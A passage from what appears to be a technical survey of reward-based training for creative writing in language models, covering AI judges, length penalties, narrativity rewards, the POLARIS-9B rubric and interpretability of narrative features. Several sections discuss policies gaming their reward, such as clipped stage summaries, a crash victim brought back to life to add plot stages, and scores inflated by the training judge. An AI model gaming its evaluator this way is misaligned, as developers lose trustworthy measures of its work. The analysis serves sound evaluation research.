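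If a model scores 2 points lower than people on a dimension and the standard error is 0.5, the shift is 4. If the standard error is 2, the shift is 1. But the standard error gets smaller as the sample grows, so testing more texts raises the shift even when the model's style is no further from the human one. Developers should compare shifts only between samples of the same size.

The choice of human texts for comparison matters as much as the formula. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), first-person pronouns, contractions and words such as "well" and "anyway" were typical of reports that students wrote before language models were available. Novices use these features more than experts do, so a model's report that lacks them could look unlike a student's and more like an expert's. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) addresses this by comparing models with people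 separately for conversation, research papers, how-to articles, news and amateur fiction.

Model habits also vary with the task. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), models paraphrasing scientific papers used more negations and adverbial clauses than the original authors, and fewer conjunctions and compound words. For a style reward, it is natural to compare the policy's outputs with texts in the requested style. If the policy has learned that style, its outputs should be closer to those texts when a user requests the style, and no closer than before when the user doesn't.

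Averages can hide sameness, because a policy that wrote only 15-word sentences would match a human average of 15. The 2026 comparison by type of text therefore also measures how much each feature varies from text to text. Phrase counts can also reveal repetition. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models drew on a smaller range of words and phrases than people. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the larger model corpus and 870 times in the human one, although raw counts are only comparable if the corpora are of similar size. The author notes that deliberate repetition can be good style, so these counts can help answer the questions about style, degree and leakage, but not the one about quality.

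### Keeping the training judge out of the test

A higher score from the judge used in training shows that a policy has learned to score well with that judge, but it doesn't show that the policy's writing has improved. Rajendhran and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge when they trained a small model to write long stories. They tested the trained model mainly with GPT-5.4, which is from another company, and repeated two of the evaluations with Claude Sonnet 5.

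Rajendhran and colleagues' pairwise ratings, however, came from Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the training judge. They argue that the ratings don't reflect Flash's preference for its own writing, because it ranked its own stories below the trained policy's. This doesn't address the more serious problem that a policy trained to score well with Flash should beat Flash's own stories when Flash is the judge, whether or not readers would agree. Flash's ratings on one set of prompts imply that the policy would beat the larger Qwen3.5-27B 68% of the time, while two human annotators put its win rate at 51%. The human study is small and used different prompts, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if the ratings partly reflected the training judge's preferences.

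The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues used WritingBench's judge to select the better half of 24,000 training examples, fine-tuned two small models on them, and tested the models with the same judge. The score of one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, rose from 7.43 to 8.49, above GPT-4o's 8.16.

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Qwen models fine-tuned on 12,000 and 24,000 examples from this collection. The two models scored almost the same on WritingBench, at 83.7 and 83.8 out of 100. If the smaller set is the half the judge selected, then the selection contributed little and most of the gain came from the examples themselves. Both models also scored about 70 on EQ-Bench's creative prompts, up from 49 before fine-tuning, so the gain wasn't confined to WritingBench.

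A test judge that differs from the training judge is still not independent of it. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that language models may share blind spots, such as a preference for a particular kind of prose. Changing the rubric as well helps only if the new one differs in substance. They treat EQ-Bench Longform as limited evidence because it overlaps with the rubric they used in training.

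### Both orders in pairwise comparison

AI judges tend to favour the text they read first. A judge might pick the first of two equally good stories 60% of the time, so a policy whose stories always came first would appear to win 60% of its comparisons. The same policy would win 40% if its stories always came second, so running every comparison in both orders brings the average back to 50%. A tester can also count a win only when the judge picks the same story both times, and record a tie otherwise.

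Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, which matters when a judge makes thousands of comparisons during training. Lei and colleagues compared each text from the policy with a reference text and scored it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. They always put the policy's text second, partly to save money and partly to make it harder for the policy to win. This is reasonable in training, because a handicap that applies equally to all of a policy's texts doesn't change their ranking. But it may hide small improvements, since a text only slightly better than the reference can still lose. In a final test, always putting the policy's text second would make the policy look worse than it is.

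### Adjusting for length

Length distorts scores in two ways, which need different corrections. A judge may prefer longer texts, a bias that style control like that used by LMSYS can correct. A model may also ignore the length the user requested. Writing a shorter story than requested can even raise its score, because there are fewer places for the plot to become incoherent.

For the second problem, Rajendhran and colleagues calculate a length ratio, LR, which is the number of words written divided by the number requested. They then adjust the score:

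$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} \times \min(LR,\; 1/LR)$$

A story of the requested length keeps its full score, while one that is half or twice that length loses half. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, Gemma 4 31B averaged 57.7 on the EQ-Bench Longform rubric and the trained policy averaged 54.3. But Gemma wrote 36% of the requested length on average, while the policy wrote 72%. Multiplying each average score by the average fraction of the requested length gives about 21 for Gemma and 39 for the policy, which puts the policy ahead.

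This calculation is approximate, because the correction should apply to each story before averaging. If one story is half the requested length and another is 1.5 times the requested length, their average LR is 1, which implies no penalty. But their individual correction factors are 0.5 and 0.67, so two equally good stories would lose about 42% of their combined score.

The formula also depends on a judgement about what users want. Someone who requests 10,000 words for a competition with a strict minimum can't use a story of 3,600, however good it is, but someone who wants something to read on a train may not mind the shorter length. Since the adjusted score can't distinguish a good story that is too short from a poor one of the right length, a developer should report quality and LR alongside it.

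Negative scores need another step, because multiplying −10 by 0.5 would raise it to −5 and reward the story for being the wrong length. The rubric that Rajendhran and colleagues used in training runs from −159 to 108, so they first convert its scores to a 0–100 scale. The conversion makes length count for much more. At 8,000 to 12,000 words, the untrained model averaged −11.8 on the original scale and the trained policy 44.1, a gap of 56 points. On the new scale, these scores become about 55 and 76. The untrained model came closer to the requested length, with an LR of 0.88, so the policy leads by only about 6 points after the length adjustment.

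## Training on narrativity

A narrativity reward depends on what happens in a text rather than on sentence quality. It is therefore the most direct way to train a model to follow requests such as "make this more like a story", provided that a scorer can measure how much of a story a text contains.

### Early rewards for plot

Researchers were using rewards to train plot generators before neural networks could write readable stories. In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write plots that end with a chosen type of event, such as characters marrying or falling in love. Each plot was a sequence of events, each reduced to a verb and up to three nouns. The training plots came from film summaries that resembled soap operas.

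A reward given only when the story reaches its goal, such as a wedding, would not guide the network through the earlier events. So the researchers scored every verb by how close to the goal it usually appears in the summaries and how often it comes before the goal. If the goal is falling in love, "meet" tends to come shortly before it and "leave" further away.

After training with the reward alone, the share of plots that reached the goal fell from 38% to 20%. It rose to 94% when the researchers also sorted the verbs into groups by score and made the network choose each verb from the next group up. The plots also became shorter, with five or six events compared with more than seven in the film summaries. Human judges found the order of events more plausible than in the untrained network's plots. But this method requires someone to choose an ending for every story, because a goal such as a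 wedding wouldn't suit a story about a flood.

### Todorov's stages as a score

Liu and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on a particular ending, and based it on Todorov's essay *The Two Principles of Narrative* (1971). On their reading, a complete narrative has five stages. For example, Marta is travelling to a wedding with the rings (equilibrium). The ferry doesn't run (disruption). She sees the kiosk shutter come down and realises there is no ferry (recognition). She asks a fisherman to take her across (attempt). He refuses, and she spends the evening on the quay (new equilibrium).

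Classical theorists of narrative treated it as something a text either is or isn't. Abbott (2011), in *Narrativity*, explains that the term still has this fixed sense, but also a scalar one that people use to compare particular narratives. Liu and colleagues take the scalar sense from the theorist Gerald Prince and measure it by counting Todorov's stages. If s is the number of different stages that a reader can find, the score is

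$$\text{narrativity} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if there is no disruption} \\ \min(s+1,\; 5) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A story with only a disruption scores 2, and a story with any four stages, including a disruption, scores 5. The researchers didn't require all five stages, to avoid penalising stories that begin in the middle of the action or end on a cliffhanger.

The annotators also rated each story from 1 to 3 on each of three other criteria: whether it was logical, rational and complete. A logical story doesn't contradict itself. In a rational story, events follow from each other, so that the whole text makes sense as a series of Todorov's stages. A complete story keeps the key stages of the story it was based on. Liu and colleagues define overall quality as the lowest of these three ratings because they consider one serious failure enough to spoil a story.

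In one of their examples, Evan is ready to buy a bicycle, goes to the store without his money, and looks around for something else he can afford or a way home. The three annotators rated it as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrativity (1–5) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Logical (1–3) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rational (1–3) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete (1–3) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Overall quality (the lowest of the three) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

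A narrativity score of 4 means that A and B each found three stages. These were probably Evan's readiness (equilibrium), the forgotten money (disruption) and the looking around (attempt). C found only two. Liu and colleagues report that readers often disagreed about whether a story opens in equilibrium or is already disrupted. That disagreement is enough to change the score by a point.

All three annotators gave the story the lowest quality rating, but for different reasons. A's only complaint was that the story never reaches a new equilibrium, whereas in the original Evan rides home. B thought it reached one that the events didn't justify. C failed the story on everything, partly because a man without money can't afford anything. A had assumed that Evan still had some everyday cash on him.

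The rule about disruptions can turn a small difference in interpretation into a large difference in score. Two of three annotators found a disruption in a story about a dull work trip to Boston and scored the story 4, while the third found none and scored it 1. If a reward uses this formula, a judge's decision about what counts as a disruption can likewise outweigh everything else in the text.

### Choosing the judges

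The stories came from TimeTravel, a dataset of five-sentence stories in which someone has changed an early event. The task is to rewrite the ending to fit the change. In one story, Kimmy's class originally lands in Paris, but in the changed version the plane crashes and kills everyone on board.

Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Olmo-3-7B each write an ending for 3,000 stories. They kept the 50 stories whose three endings differed most and added the human ending for each, giving 200 retellings. The annotators were coauthors, but they didn't know which endings were human. Liu and colleagues used the ratings only to choose the AI judges, not to train a policy.

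The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the stories matched the annotators' ranking (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). For comparison, the first row shows how closely one annotator's ranking matched the other two's, on average.

| | Logical | Rational | Complete | Narrativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
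| M-Prometheus-14B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Selene-1-mini-8B | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Gemini did about as well as a human annotator. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because its scores were compared with the median of three annotators, while each annotator's were compared with the median of the other two. The correlations also don't measure how generous each annotator was. Annotators A and B gave about half the stories the top narrativity score, while C gave it to 14%.

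The researchers kept Gemini for the final test and used Selene, a much smaller model, to supply the narrativity reward. M-Prometheus supplied a comparison reward, an overall quality score from 1 to 3. Having a judge give reasons before its score improved its agreement with the annotators but took too much compute to use in training, so the judges gave only a score.

A correlation of 0.39 is low for a training signal, and it may not measure how well Selene distinguishes between retellings of the same story, which is all that matters for GRPO. The 200 retellings came from 50 stories, so some of the correlation could come from Selene scoring the more eventful stories higher.

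### Results for three models

In each GRPO step, the policy wrote 16 endings for a story and Selene scored them. The penalty for very long retellings was sensible, because a longer text has room for more stages. Each run took between half an hour and four hours on one GPU. For comparison, the researchers trained SFT models on the human endings.

Gemini then rated the endings that each model wrote for 1,871 test stories. Each cell gives the average narrativity out of 5, followed by the average overall quality out of 3.

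| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.35 / 2.08 | 4.55 / 1.94 | 4.33 / 2.22 |
| SFT | 4.69 / 2.26 | 4.69 / 2.32 | 4.65 / 2.21 |
| Reward for overall quality | 4.53 / 2.40 | 4.36 / 2.02 | 4.46 / 2.33 |
| Reward for narrativity | 4.73 / 2.55 | 4.89 / 2.52 | 4.90 / 2.43 |

The human endings averaged 4.72 for narrativity and 2.81 for quality. The narrativity reward gave the best results on both measures for all three models. Surprisingly, it raised overall quality more than the reward for overall quality did. Llama's quality score rose from 2.080 to 2.554, which closed about two thirds of the gap to the human endings. Qwen's gap closed by a similar share and Olmo's by about a third.

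The SFT models did badly on logic because they often copied the original ending word for word. In their versions of Kimmy's story, everyone dies in the crash and then goes shopping in Paris. The human endings reuse much of the original wording, so models trained on them would naturally learn to copy. Copying also preserves the original's stages, so the SFT models scored highest on completeness. For Llama, the difference in narrativity between SFT and training with the narrativity reward wasn't statistically significant.

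### The same reward from a different judge

Liu and colleagues also trained Llama with other combinations of reward and judge. These are Gemini's ratings of the results:

| Reward | Source of the score | Narrativity | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.35 | 2.08 |
| Narrativity | Selene | 4.73 | 2.55 |
| Narrativity | M-Prometheus | 4.22 | 2.06 |
| Overall quality, 3-point scale | Selene | 4.49 | 1.76 |
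| Overall quality, 3-point scale | M-Prometheus | 4.53 | 2.40 |
| Overall quality, 5-point scale | M-Prometheus | 4.53 | 2.02 |
| Word overlap with a reference ending | A program | 4.63 | 1.95 |

With M-Prometheus as the judge, the narrativity reward made Llama's stories slightly less narrative than before training. Both runs used Todorov's theory, so the success of the main experiment depended on its judge, Selene, as well as on the theory. The paper gives only one result for each combination, so chance variation between runs could explain some of the difference.

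The judges' generosity may explain part of the result. On the annotated stories, M-Prometheus gave the human endings a perfect average of 5 for narrativity and Qwen's endings 4.88, while Selene gave them 3.62 and 3.42. A group in which every ending scores 5 provides no training signal for GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that Selene's harsher scoring may have made it more effective for training narrativity. M-Prometheus's generosity could explain a lack of progress under that judge, but not the drop.

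Selene's reward worked poorly for training overall quality. Llama's logic rating fell from 2.74 to 1.82 after training on it, perhaps because Selene's judgements of logic were unrelated to the annotators'. Developers should therefore check a judge separately on each quality it will reward, since an average over several qualities would hide a failure on one of them.

The researchers tried the 5-point scale hoping that finer distinctions would give GRPO more information to learn from. Logic and rationality rose to the highest levels of any version of Llama, but completeness fell to the lowest, which reduced overall quality. The word-overlap reward taught Llama to copy, and the resulting model had higher narrativity but lower quality than the original.

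### Whether more narrativity means better stories

The main results suggest that learning narrative structure makes a model's stories better in general, but some of the improvement follows from how Liu and colleagues define quality. Two of their three criteria, rationality and completeness, refer to Todorov's stages, so a policy that learns the stages should score higher on both. The score for logic, which is defined without the stages, rose by 0.35 points for Qwen but by only 0.05 for Llama and 0.03 for Olmo.

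The comparison with human endings also counts against a simple link between narrativity and quality. All three narrativity-trained models scored higher than the human endings on narrativity, although Llama did so by only 0.015 points, and lower on quality. The four sets of endings rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Four averages are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a policy can exceed the human level of narrativity and still write worse endings.

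Kimmy's story shows how this can happen. In the human-written ending, her parents plan the funeral. The narrativity-trained Llama made Kimmy the only survivor, clinging to debris until rescuers came, and Qwen had her survive "miraculously" and explore Paris. Gemini gave both endings 5 for narrativity but 1 for logic, because the crash had killed everyone on board. A dead character can't attempt to fix anything, so bringing her back to life is an easy way to add the missing stages. The paper's main text attributes a sensible ending about finding the wreckage to the narrativity-trained Llama, but its appendix attributes the same ending to the model trained on overall quality.

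An ending can get full marks on every criterion without being well written. Olmo's version finishes: "The tragedy ended hope; Paris dreams faded. The story closed with silent sorrow." Gemini gave it full marks, 5 for narrativity and 3 for each of the other criteria. Annotators were also told to ignore the quality of the style, so this isn't a mistake by the judge. "Quality" in this study means that the story is coherent, so the results don't show whether the prose got better or worse.

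Judging from the printed examples, the writing may have become more clipped. Qwen's ending to a story about a tavern begins, "They ordered drinks, then debated chess. Max won, but May vowed to train." A policy can supply a stage in one short clause, and writing a scene instead doesn't raise the score. Several endings also open with a word or phrase that supplies the recognition stage, such as "Panicked", "Grief-stricken" or "Realising the mix-up". This could become a stylistic tic. However, one ending from the model trained on overall quality also starts with "Panicked", and a few examples can't show how common the habit is. Counting such openings in all 1,871 endings would be an easy way to find out.

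Gemini's ratings of individual stories are not very reliable either. Four models gave the same ending, word for word, to a story about a school trip to the theatre, but Gemini scored its narrativity as 3 for three of them and 5 for the fourth. If such errors are random, they mostly cancel out over 1,871 stories.

The most direct evidence of quality comes from a blind preference check on 100 stories, in which the reward-trained model's version won against the SFT model's 72% of the time. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the only annotator was an author of the paper and so knew what the training was meant to achieve. The stories were also only five sentences long, which leaves little room for pacing, voice or other qualities a longer story needs.

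In this check, the SFT model had the higher narrativity score, but the annotator mostly chose the other model's stories. The result is encouraging for the training method but not for narrativity as a measure of quality. The annotator may have disliked the contradictions that SFT's copying produces, which a count of stages can miss.

### Narrativity inside a model

A judge's narrativity score could reflect little more than the wording of its prompt. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead looked for narrativity in the internal workings of GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the theorist David Herman's definition rather than Todorov's stages, and scored narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5: agency (how far the text follows characters who act and experience things), event sequencing, and world building.

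Three language models rated the narrativity of 13,530 short passages, from fairy tales and memoirs to legal contracts and scientific abstracts. The researchers then ran the passages through each model under study and picked out the internal components whose activity correlated with narrativity at 0.5 or higher. These included attention heads, which move information between words, individual neurons, and features found by sparse autoencoders. In Llama, they found 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features (about 0.1% of all features).

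Correlation doesn't show that a model uses these components, so the researchers switched them off and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token on 394 other passages that people had rated. Switching off Llama's 1,211 features hurt prediction more on more narrative passages, with a correlation of 0.84. Switching off the same number of random features gave a correlation of 0.04. Switching off neurons gave similar but weaker results, and switching off attention heads had little effect.

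Switching off the features also changed what the models wrote. When asked for a story, Gemma and Llama wrote texts that scored 1.0 to 1.9 points lower on each of the three ratings. With random features switched off, the drop was less than half a point. For example, when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. With its agency features switched off, it began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

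Liu, Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the models needed these features to understand stories. Removing them lowered Gemma's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short English story by 9 percentage points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6 points more. There was no comparable loss on elementary science questions. Gemma also did worse on stories in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but Llama didn't.

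This is good evidence that the models rely on these features when they process stories, but it is less clear what the features represent. According to automatically generated descriptions, some respond to punctuation and sentence endings, including one in Gemma that had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. That correlation may arise simply because stories have more full stops than legal contracts. The comparison with random features may also be too easy, since switching off rarely active features has little effect. A stricter comparison would use features that are just as active but unrelated to narrative.

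Herman's three ratings don't correspond neatly to separate parts of the models. Switching off the agency features damaged event sequencing more than switching off the event features did, and the world-building features had no distinctive effect on world building. The models seem to organise stories mainly around characters. Todorov's score does not reward following one character, and Olmo's ending to Kimmy's story got full marks even though it had no characters, only a world in mourning. A reward that included agency might have scored that ending lower, but the study did not train a policy on any reward.

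The researchers suggest that developers could turn these features down when a user wants technical or scientific writing. In principle, this could also limit how much a narrativity reward affects emails and reports. But the same features help the models follow stories, so a model with them turned down might write a plainer report but misread an account of events it was supposed to summarise.

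## Training on a written rubric scored by an AI judge

If the reward only counts plot stages, a policy can get the maximum score by writing clipped summaries. A rubric lets a developer reward plot and prose together. Rajendhran and colleagues used such a rubric to train POLARIS-9B, a story-writing model with nine billion parameters. They published the whole rubric, along with several problems they found in it during training.

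### Six merits and ten faults

The rubric has six merits, worth up to 100 points in total, and ten faults, which can cost a story up to 151.

| Merit | Points | Fault | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the prompt | 15 | Breaking the prompt's rules | 15 |
| Arc, pacing and ending | 20 | Contradictions and confusing point of view | 20 |
| Depth of character | 15 | Stock phrases and templates | 15 |
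| Distinctive voice | 15 | Summary and abstraction | 15 |
| Scenes and sensory detail | 20 | Over-explanation and repetition | 15 |
| Theme, emotion and subtext | 15 | Drift and padding | 20 |
| | | Poor dialogue | 15 |
| | | Mechanical errors | 8 |
| | | Predictability | 8 |
| | | Overwrought language | 20 |

Merits apply to the story as a whole, while faults usually occur in particular passages. The judge has to support its scores with quotations of at most 12 words and must not deduct points twice for the same flaw. If it is unclear whether an odd choice is deliberate, the judge should usually score it as deliberate.

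Since no list is complete, the judge can add up to 8 points for an excellence that the merits don't cover and subtract up to 8 for a failure that the faults don't cover. For a bonus, it has to name a specific effect at a specific moment in the story, because general praise such as "beautiful prose" earns nothing. The bonus also counts for nothing if the faults add up to more than half the merits. The score is then

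$$\text{score} = \text{merits} - \text{faults} + \text{bonus} - \text{penalty}$$

A story with 70 points for merits, 20 for faults, a bonus of 4 and no penalty scores 54.

### From score to reward

During training, Gemini 3 Flash scored each story, and the trainer divided the score by the maximum of 108. It then subtracted penalties for repetition, for the wrong length and for nearly empty texts, and multiplied the result by a length factor:

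$$\ell(n) = \max\left(0.15,\; \sqrt{n / n_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

Here n is the number of words written and n_target is the number requested. Suppose two stories score 54, which becomes 0.5, and the requested length is 3,000 words. A 3,000-word story keeps its 0.5. A 2,000-word story loses 0.17 for its length, and the factor of 0.82 then reduces the remaining 0.33 to 0.27.

Rajendhran and colleagues added the factor because short stories, which give a judge fewer sentences to fault, were receiving inflated scores. A heavier length penalty often made training unstable, so they chose a square root, which reduces the reward more gently.

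As printed, the formula's length factor has no upper limit, so a 3,750-word story would earn 12% more than an equally good one of 3,000 words. The trained policy didn't exploit this. It wrote 99% of the requested length on average on prompts for up to 4,000 words, the range it trained on. The factor also shrinks negative rewards for short stories, so a terrible 300-word fragment can score higher than an equally terrible 3,000-word story. This probably mattered little, because the untrained model's stories averaged 35 points at those lengths.

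### A human story in every group

Progress in GRPO slows when a policy's stories all start to get similar scores. Rajendhran and colleagues address this with human-reference injection, which adds a published story to each group. They had Gemini 3 Flash write a prompt for each of 1,388 stories from 100 anthologies. Each group contains five stories the policy writes for a prompt, plus the original story. Although the policy didn't write the original, the trainer can calculate the probability the policy assigns to each token in it, and so can increase those probabilities.

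The judge scores the human story by the same rubric. The mean and standard deviation come from the policy's five stories only, and a weight, alpha, limits the influence of the human one:

$$A^* = \alpha\, \frac{r^* - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_5)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_5)}$$

Alpha, which scales the advantage of a human story, rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. If the policy's stories earn rewards of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, their mean is 0.40 and their standard deviation is 0.07, so the best of them has an advantage of 1.41. A human story with a reward of 0.63 would have an advantage of 3.25 at full weight, but an alpha of 0.4 reduces this to 1.30. The human story therefore influences the policy slightly less than the policy's own best story does.

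If the five rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.02, the human story's advantage would be 4.6. The human story thus has the most influence when the policy's own stories provide the least information. But if the human story scores below the policy's average, its advantage is negative and training makes it less probable.

One run took about 48 hours on four GPUs and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge. The researchers turned off the KL penalty, but the policy stayed close to the original model, presumably because the learning rate was low and the run lasted only 160 steps. Scores on the validation prompts were still rising when training stopped.

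Training on whole published stories also raises legal and ethical concerns. Given the reasoning text used in training and the first 50 to 200 tokens of a story, POLARIS-9B reproduced the next 2,048 tokens exactly in 6–7% of tests. It never did so in 500 attempts with only the prompt. The researchers restrict access to this model and publicly release only a version trained without the human stories.

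### What the training improved

GPT-5.4 scored the trained models on 180 new prompts using the same rubric. The last column gives its scores out of 100 on the EQ-Bench Longform rubric.

| | All lengths | 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| SFT on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 | 26.0 |
| GRPO without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
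| GRPO with human stories (POLARIS-9B) | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |

Plain GRPO accounts for 31 of the 34 points gained, so most of the improvement came from the rubric and its judge. Human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 at the longest lengths, although training used no story longer than 4,000 words. Each version had only one training run, so chance could explain a difference of this size.

SFT made the model much worse. On requests for 1,000 to 2,000 words, it wrote four times too much. SFT worked well in the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, but they fine-tuned GPT-4o, probably a much larger model, on short passages by one author at a time. The small model here failed at the harder task of learning from 1,388 whole stories by 431 authors.

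The researchers also hired two annotators with experience in copyediting or freelance writing to rate 60 texts that three models wrote for 20 prompts. POLARIS-9B was rated higher than the untrained model in 23 of 40 comparisons and lower in 9, with 8 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 67.5%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The annotators rated POLARIS-9B about level with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size.

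This is reasonable evidence that the gain in score reflects a real improvement, but weak evidence of how large that improvement is. The annotators' ratings of the same text differed by an average of 1.1 points on a five-point scale. One annotator gave a ghost story 4 and praised its creativity, while the other gave it 1 and said it wasn't a ghost story. The AI judge gave it 83 out of 100.

### The penalty for purple prose

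The first version of the rubric had no penalty for overwrought language. Rajendhran and colleagues added one after finding that models rewarded for the rubric's merits wrote purple prose. The penalty covers forced metaphors, impressive-sounding nonsense and too many figures of speech, even when each one works on its own.

EQ-Bench Longform has separate scores for several faults, from 0 to 20, with higher scores for worse writing. GPT-5.4 was again the judge.

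| Fault | Untrained | POLARIS-9B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurish writing | 11.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Weak dialogue | 11.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Telling instead of showing | 13.9 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Purple prose | 15.5 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
| Forced poetry or metaphor | 17.4 | 16.3 | 8.4 |

Training roughly halved the first two faults but barely affected the last two. The penalty may have kept the prose from getting more purple, since rewarding the merits would otherwise have encouraged it, but it didn't remove the purple prose the model started with. The annotators also found the language heavy and full of jargon, though they liked the stories' ambition. A story about a hacker on a first date describes the meeting as "Initial handshake successful", and one annotator found the story "buried under a bit too much jargon".

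The researchers suggest that purple prose may be more deeply rooted in the original model than faults such as weak structure. Another possible reason is that the policy learns only from the total score. If an elaborate image earns three points for voice and two for sensory detail but loses four for overwrought language, it still raises the total by one. The rubric offers up to 35 points for voice and sensory detail, and the judge checks for detail that appeals to several senses. Raising the penalty until such an image lowered the total might work better, but only if the judge can recognise bad imagery. Heilig's test with nonsense sentences gives some reason to doubt that it can, although he tested OpenAI's models, not the Gemini model used here.

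A very heavy penalty causes the opposite problem. EQ-Bench Longform's official formula gives forced poetry five times the weight of any other quality or fault. The SFT model, whose stories were incoherent but plain, scored about 88 out of 100 for avoiding forced poetry, while POLARIS-9B scored about 6. The SFT model's total was therefore 41.9, above the untrained model's 32.2 and close to POLARIS-9B's 45.7. The easiest way to avoid bad metaphors is to write none, so a reward dominated by this penalty would favour unambitious prose.

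### GPT-5.4 above published stories

On the POLARIS rubric, GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average score of 72.4 and the published human stories 68.7. An obvious explanation is that GPT-5.4 prefers its own writing, which can be tested using the researchers' comparison of three judges. Each cell shows the average score for GPT-5.4's stories, then the average for the human stories.

| Judge | POLARIS rubric (an earlier version) | EQ-Bench Longform |
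|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.4 / 83.3 | 74.9 / 81.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.5 / 78.7 | 65.6 / 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8 / 70.3 | 70.2 / 68.3 |

On EQ-Bench Longform, only GPT-5.4 ranked its own stories first, as it would if it preferred its own writing. But on the POLARIS rubric, all three judges ranked GPT-5.4's stories first, so something about the rubric itself must favour them. The rubric may penalise many things that published authors do on purpose, such as summarising ten years in a paragraph or stating a theme outright. A judge that recognised these choices as deliberate should not deduct points, but recognising them takes the literary judgement that the rubric was meant to supply.

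The ranking also depended on the length requested. GPT-5.4 outscored the human stories by 76.9 to 68.1 on requests for up to 4,000 words, where it wrote 39% more than requested. The human stories led by 71.4 to 59.5 on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words.

No person in the POLARIS study compared GPT-5.4's stories with the published ones, so the judges' ranking isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 writes better fiction. Some readers may still agree with the judges, as the general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues might have.

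Given this ranking, training on the rubric can't get a policy all the way to writing like published fiction. A policy that wrote like GPT-5.4 would often score higher than the human story in its group, and human-reference injection would then push it away from that story. Gemini 3 Flash's pairwise ratings suggest that POLARIS-9B was already close to this point on the training judge's scale, since they imply that a human story would beat one of its stories only 56% of the time.

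### Greetings and a judge that learns from its mistakes

A rubric can also fail because the judge applies it badly. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, tried to improve the judge before training the policy. Their task was to write short Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or the purchase of a new car.

One method uses three language models in a contest. A Generator writes bad greetings that are hard to tell from good ones, and a Detector marks each greeting 1 for good or 0 for bad. When the Detector is wrong, a Reflector works out why and gives advice, such as paying more attention to emotional flatness. The contest refines the Detector's prompt, and the Detector then supplies the reward.

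Wei and colleagues tested the Detector on 1,000 greetings that users had often clicked on and copied and 1,000 that they hadn't. The paper's reported precision and recall imply that it accepted 98% of the popular greetings. The contest with the Reflector made the Detector stricter, but it still accepted about 27% of the unpopular greetings, compared with about 46% without the Reflector.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with this judge. For comparison, they also trained it with a reward model fitted to preference pairs that a separate group of AI agents had selected through debate. Human evaluators scored the greetings from 1 to 3 on language (weighted 30%), creativity (30%), emotional resonance (15%), cultural fit (15%) and richness (10%). A greeting counted as acceptable if its weighted average was at least 2. The table gives the percentage of acceptable greetings.

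| | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| SFT | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Judge as reward | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| SFT, then reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| SFT, then judge as reward | 93.0 | 90.2 |

The paper calls the judge's results demonstrably better than the reward model's, but the differences are only 0.4 and 1.2 points. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests about 500 greetings per model and a margin of error of roughly two points. The judge's practical advantages are clearer. Training with the judge needed no SFT first, whereas training with the reward model failed to converge without it. The researchers also didn't have to build a dataset of nearly 8,000 pairs for the judge.

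The policy also showed little sign of having learned to exploit the judge. The judge accepted 96.6% of its greetings for common occasions, and human evaluators accepted 95.0%. The 0-or-1 reward may have helped, because adding another flourish to an acceptable greeting does not increase the reward. Under the POLARIS rubric, however, a policy can keep raising its score by adding more of a quality the rubric rewards.

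A pass mark also has drawbacks. If 95% of a policy's greetings pass, about two thirds of groups of eight will contain only passes, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. An excellent greeting also earns the same reward as an adequate one, so a pass mark is better suited to greetings than to fiction. And because the reward scores each greeting alone, it would not discourage the policy from sending everyone much the same message.

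### The funniest joke, according to GPT-4.1

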